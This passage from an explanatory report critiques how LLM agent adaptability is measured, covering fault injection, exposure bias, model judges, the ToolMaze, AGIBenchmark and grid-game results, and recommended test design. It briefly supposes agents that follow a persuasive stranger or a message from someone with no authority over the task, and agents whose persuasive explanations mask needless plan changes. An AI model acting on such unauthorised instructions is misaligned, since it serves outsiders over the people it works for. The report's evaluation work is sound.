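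To control for differences in ability, an evaluator could instead score each agent only on the tasks it solved before the change. But each agent would then have a different set of tasks, and a stronger agent's set would usually include harder ones. The set would also include tasks that the agent solved by luck. Suppose an agent has an independent 50% chance of solving each task, with or without the change. It will solve only about half of the changed versions of the tasks it solved before, so it will appear to have lost half of its successes even though the change had no effect. Running each original task several times would reduce this error.

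#### Unequal exposure

When faults are injected at random, agents may also encounter different numbers of them. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injected random faults into tool calls and compared two agent designs. An agent that alternated between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%). A version of Reflexion, which also reflects on its failures, recovered from 35 of 52 (67%) and made more extra tool calls per fault. With so few faults, the difference in recovery rates could be due to chance.

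An agent's skill can also affect whether it reaches the fault. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 runs. One reaches the fault in 90 runs and recovers in 60. The other gets stuck early in most runs, reaches the fault in only 30 and recovers in 25. The second agent has a higher recovery rate among runs that reached the fault (83% against 67%) but recovers in far fewer runs overall. In AGIBenchmark, Zhu and colleagues keep every assigned run in the main comparison because agents partly determine whether they reach the change. The recovery rate is still useful for diagnosis, so an evaluator should report it with the number of runs that reached the change.

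ToolMaze's average recovery cost can make an agent's recovery look more efficient than it was, because Zhu and colleagues include runs that never met the fault and score them zero. A run that meets the fault and fails scores 1, while a successful recovery scores less, depending on how many unnecessary calls the agent makes. With explicit, temporary faults, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B failed more than half of its tasks, yet its average recovery cost was only 32%. At least 19% of its runs must therefore have failed without meeting the fault, and their zero scores lowered the average.

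In DynaRev, revisions that an agent never receives lower its final score, but Zhang and colleagues exclude them from the measure of immediate responses. An agent that gets stuck early and never receives the later revisions can therefore score well on immediate responses and badly overall without ignoring any message.

Some scores also depend on the number of changes in the test. Ye multiplies together the shares of correctly directed calls after each change, so an agent that directs 80% of its calls correctly after every change scores 0.80 on a test with one change and 0.51 on a test with three, though it is equally adaptable in both.

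### Using a model to judge a change of plan

Ordinary code can often check whether an agent finished its task. In all 1,080 AGIBenchmark runs, a second scoring program's result matched the original's on whether the agent had reached its goal. The same AI coding assistant had helped with both programs, so both may contain the same misreadings of the tasks, but the results did not depend on a judge whose standards could change between runs. Whether a new plan was justified is harder to check with code, because many plans may be reasonable.

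*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* uses six judges in its Goal-Plan-Action framework, each covering a different kind of fault. One of them, the Plan Quality judge, assesses new plans. Together, the six judges found 267 of the 281 errors that people had marked in 59 runs by research agents. A single general-purpose judge found at most 154.

The evidence for the Plan Quality judge is much weaker. Only 14 of the 281 errors concerned plan quality. Its reported recall of 71.4% and precision of 37.0% mean that it found 10 of them and also flagged 17 errors that the annotators had not put in this category. Its accuracy was 92.5%, lower than the 95.0% that a judge would have scored by flagging nothing. The annotators had missed some genuine errors, so the judge's precision may be better than 37.0%. But the 14 errors covered bad plans in general, so they provide very little evidence on whether the judge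 can recognise an unjustified replan.

The judge was also the least consistent of the six on these runs. Its agreement with itself over five repetitions was 0.628, where 1 is perfect. The researchers raised this to 0.814 by automatically rewriting its prompt to reduce the variation in its scores. The new prompt makes the scores more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate, since a judge can make the same mistake every time.

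The framework has gaps that better prompts can't fix. In two of the study's three datasets, the records did not include the agents' plans, so the researchers could not use the Plan Quality judge. That judge also has no new plan to assess when an agent never replans. A separate judge checks whether agents acknowledge errors and recover from them, but it needs evidence of an error. If a fare tool silently returns yesterday's prices, the record may contain no sign that the agent should have changed its plan.

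An evaluator can test a judge the same way as an agent, by showing it pairs of similar runs and calculating its hit and false-alarm rates. In each pair, a change of plan is known to be justified in one run and needless in the other. Without this test, a high adaptability score may only mean that the agent gives persuasive reasons for its changes.

### Whether adaptability is one trait

A general adaptability score makes most sense if agents that handle one kind of change well also handle others well. AGNI provides some evidence that they do. Its seven models rank similarly on all three sets of tasks when ordered by the share of successes they lost after a change, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.93. However, all three sets involve command-line work, and the same method created the changes. General ability may also explain part of the agreement, because models that did better on the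 original tasks tended to lose a smaller share of their successes.

Dong and colleagues' results suggest that a model's sensitivity carries over between tests better than its readiness to act (its criterion). Models with higher sensitivity on FLIPACT also had higher sensitivity on three of four other benchmarks, even after allowing for model size. A model's criterion on FLIPACT had almost no correlation with its criterion on three of the four. The correlation with the remaining benchmark was 0.51, but it depended on just three models. However, models trained to act more readily on FLIPACT also did so on six other benchmarks. Models may therefore have a common tendency to act across tests, with the wording and format of each test also having a large effect.

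Comparisons between individual models give less support to the idea that adaptability is a general trait. With no warning, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded on 31.2% and 31.1% of the ToolMaze tasks that included failures. In Ye's test, GPT-5.5 completed many more requests than DeepSeek V4 Pro after a new tool group took over, but it directed a smaller share of its calls to that group. Two models can't establish a general pattern, but which of these two looks more adaptable depends on the test and the measure.

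#### The grid game

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested several circumstances in one game. An agent moves around a square grid, collects three key fragments and leaves through a door. It sees only the 25 squares around it, and four complications make the task harder:

- The agent can't see the whole map and has to discover hidden rules.
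- The environment changes. Hazards spread, conditions shift every 25 steps, and the game moves the agent to another square every 50.
- Observations contain errors, and some moves fail at random.
- The agent's own abilities change every 100 steps, for example by making its moves less reliable.

With all four active, each model played 50 games on each size of grid. The table shows the percentage it won.

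| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The best model changed with the size of the grid. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attribute this to differences in strategy, but the evidence for these changes in rank is weak. On the smallest grid, Gemini 3 Pro led by only one game. On the middle grid, Gemini 3 Flash won 21 games to Gemini 3 Pro's 14, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

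The ranking also changed with the measure. GPT-5 mini consistently used the fewest steps, but it won fewer games than the leading models on the two smaller grids. The average number of steps includes only won games, so GPT-5 mini may look efficient partly because it won mainly the shorter games. Apart from Qwen3-235B's single win, average wins took between 23 and 85 steps. Many wins therefore ended before the agent's abilities changed at step 100, so they provide no evidence about how agents handle that change.

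Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then tested individual complications, such as observation errors or being moved to another square, with the others switched off. Some models did better when the game became harder. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it was moved every ten steps, perhaps because this helped it to explore, but it did worse when the moves were less frequent. Each point in these comparisons is based on only five games. An agent with a true win rate of 60% would win all five about 8% of the time, and at most one about 9% of the time, so many of the rises and falls in win rate could be noise.

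The game suggests that different circumstances may favour different strategies, but it can't show how many separate abilities are involved. To find out, researchers would need to give many agents several tests of each kind of change and check whether the results still correlate after controlling for success on unchanged tasks. The tests would also need to include changes of goal and of standing instructions, because an agent might revise its plans well and still follow a persuasive stranger or save bad advice, and the game includes neither situation.

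### What a sound test needs

A test of adaptability needs runs that call for change and runs that don't, with similar signals in both. A booking test could use four versions of each task:

| Is the 10:40 still on sale? | What happens when the agent opens the booking page | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The page loads | Book the 10:40 |
| Yes | The page times out once, then loads | Try again and book the 10:40 |
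| No | The page reports no seats | Book the 13:15 |
| No | The page times out once, then reports no seats | Try again, then book the 13:15 |

An agent that switches flights after every error passes the third and fourth versions but fails the second. An agent that never switches passes only the first two. More versions could add a cheaper flight, a sold-out flight that isn't listed as sold out, or a message from someone who has no authority to change the trip.

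The evaluator should also do the following:

- **Record the trigger and the signal separately.** The evaluator needs to know when the flight sold out, when the agent could first have found out, and what checking would have cost.
- **Check what changed and who authorised it.** Asking or stopping should earn full credit when it is the right response.
- **Report exposure.** The results should show how many runs reached the change, the success rate among those runs and the success rate among all assigned runs.
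- **Vary the share of runs that call for change.** An agent may learn to expect a change in every run. The evaluator can also check whether its behaviour stays sensible when changes are rare.
- **Test any model judge.** The judge should first assess runs with known answers, including needless changes that still led to an acceptable result.

The test must also include enough runs to distinguish real differences between agents from chance. With 20 runs of each kind, the difference of 0.78 in sensitivity between agents A and B would have a standard error of about 0.68, so it could easily be due to chance. If the runs are independent, the evaluator would need about 60 of each kind for the difference to be twice its standard error.

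Results from different agents are often not independent, because several agents attempt the same tasks. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) accounts for this in its test of advisory messages about silent tool failures. It ran 80 ToolMaze tasks with and without the messages, in random order, and used a statistical test based on the pairs of runs in which only one succeeded. When combining results from four models, it grouped the results by task, so that four failures on one badly designed task did not count as four independent pieces of evidence.

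For AGIBenchmark's corrections, 72 pairs of runs had different outcomes, with 52 losses and 20 gains. If the pairs were independent, chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand times. But they come from only 24 tasks, and one finance task accounts for seven of the losses, so Zhu and colleagues report the counts without treating the models as separate experiments.

### The case against a single score

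Developers have good reasons to want a single score, since training usually needs one, a ranking is easier to read than a table, and a deployer eventually has to choose an agent. But combining results into one score can remove a lot of information, as existing combined scores show.

The main score in AgentChangeBench, which Rana and colleagues call a task success rate, is a weighted average of actions (45%), compliance with behavioural rules (30%) and communication (25%). An agent that communicates well and follows the rules but takes none of the required actions can therefore score 55%. On new airline and retail tasks, the share of tasks that GPT-4o or Gemini completed in every repeated run often fell to zero, while the weighted scores stayed at roughly 40% to 60%. Partial credit can help identify where an agent goes wrong, but calling it success is misleading.

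ToolMaze's combined score averages success, recovery and one minus the recovery cost. Agents with similar combined scores can still differ in ways that would matter to most deployers. Without a warning about failures, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 31.6 and GLM-5.1 scored 32.3, but when every tool worked, Qwen completed 42.0% of tasks and GLM completed 75.8%.

A better-designed average would still need weights, and these depend on the deployment. Gupta maps how an agent's success changes with repeated runs, reworded requests and tool faults, and also condenses the map into a single number, the "volume". An agent that handles rewording badly could have the same volume as one that handles faults badly. A company whose tools rarely fail but whose customers phrase requests in many ways would therefore learn more from the map than from the volume.

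The most defensible single number is the expected loss for a specified use, reported with the share of runs that call for change and the loss assigned to each error. If evaluators publish the hit and false-alarm rates for each kind of change, a deployer can calculate this number and update it when circumstances change. With the invented figures and equal losses for misses and false alarms, a travel company would prefer agent B when 10% of bookings run into trouble. During an airport strike that disrupts 90% of bookings, it would prefer A, or could tell B to switch flights more readily.
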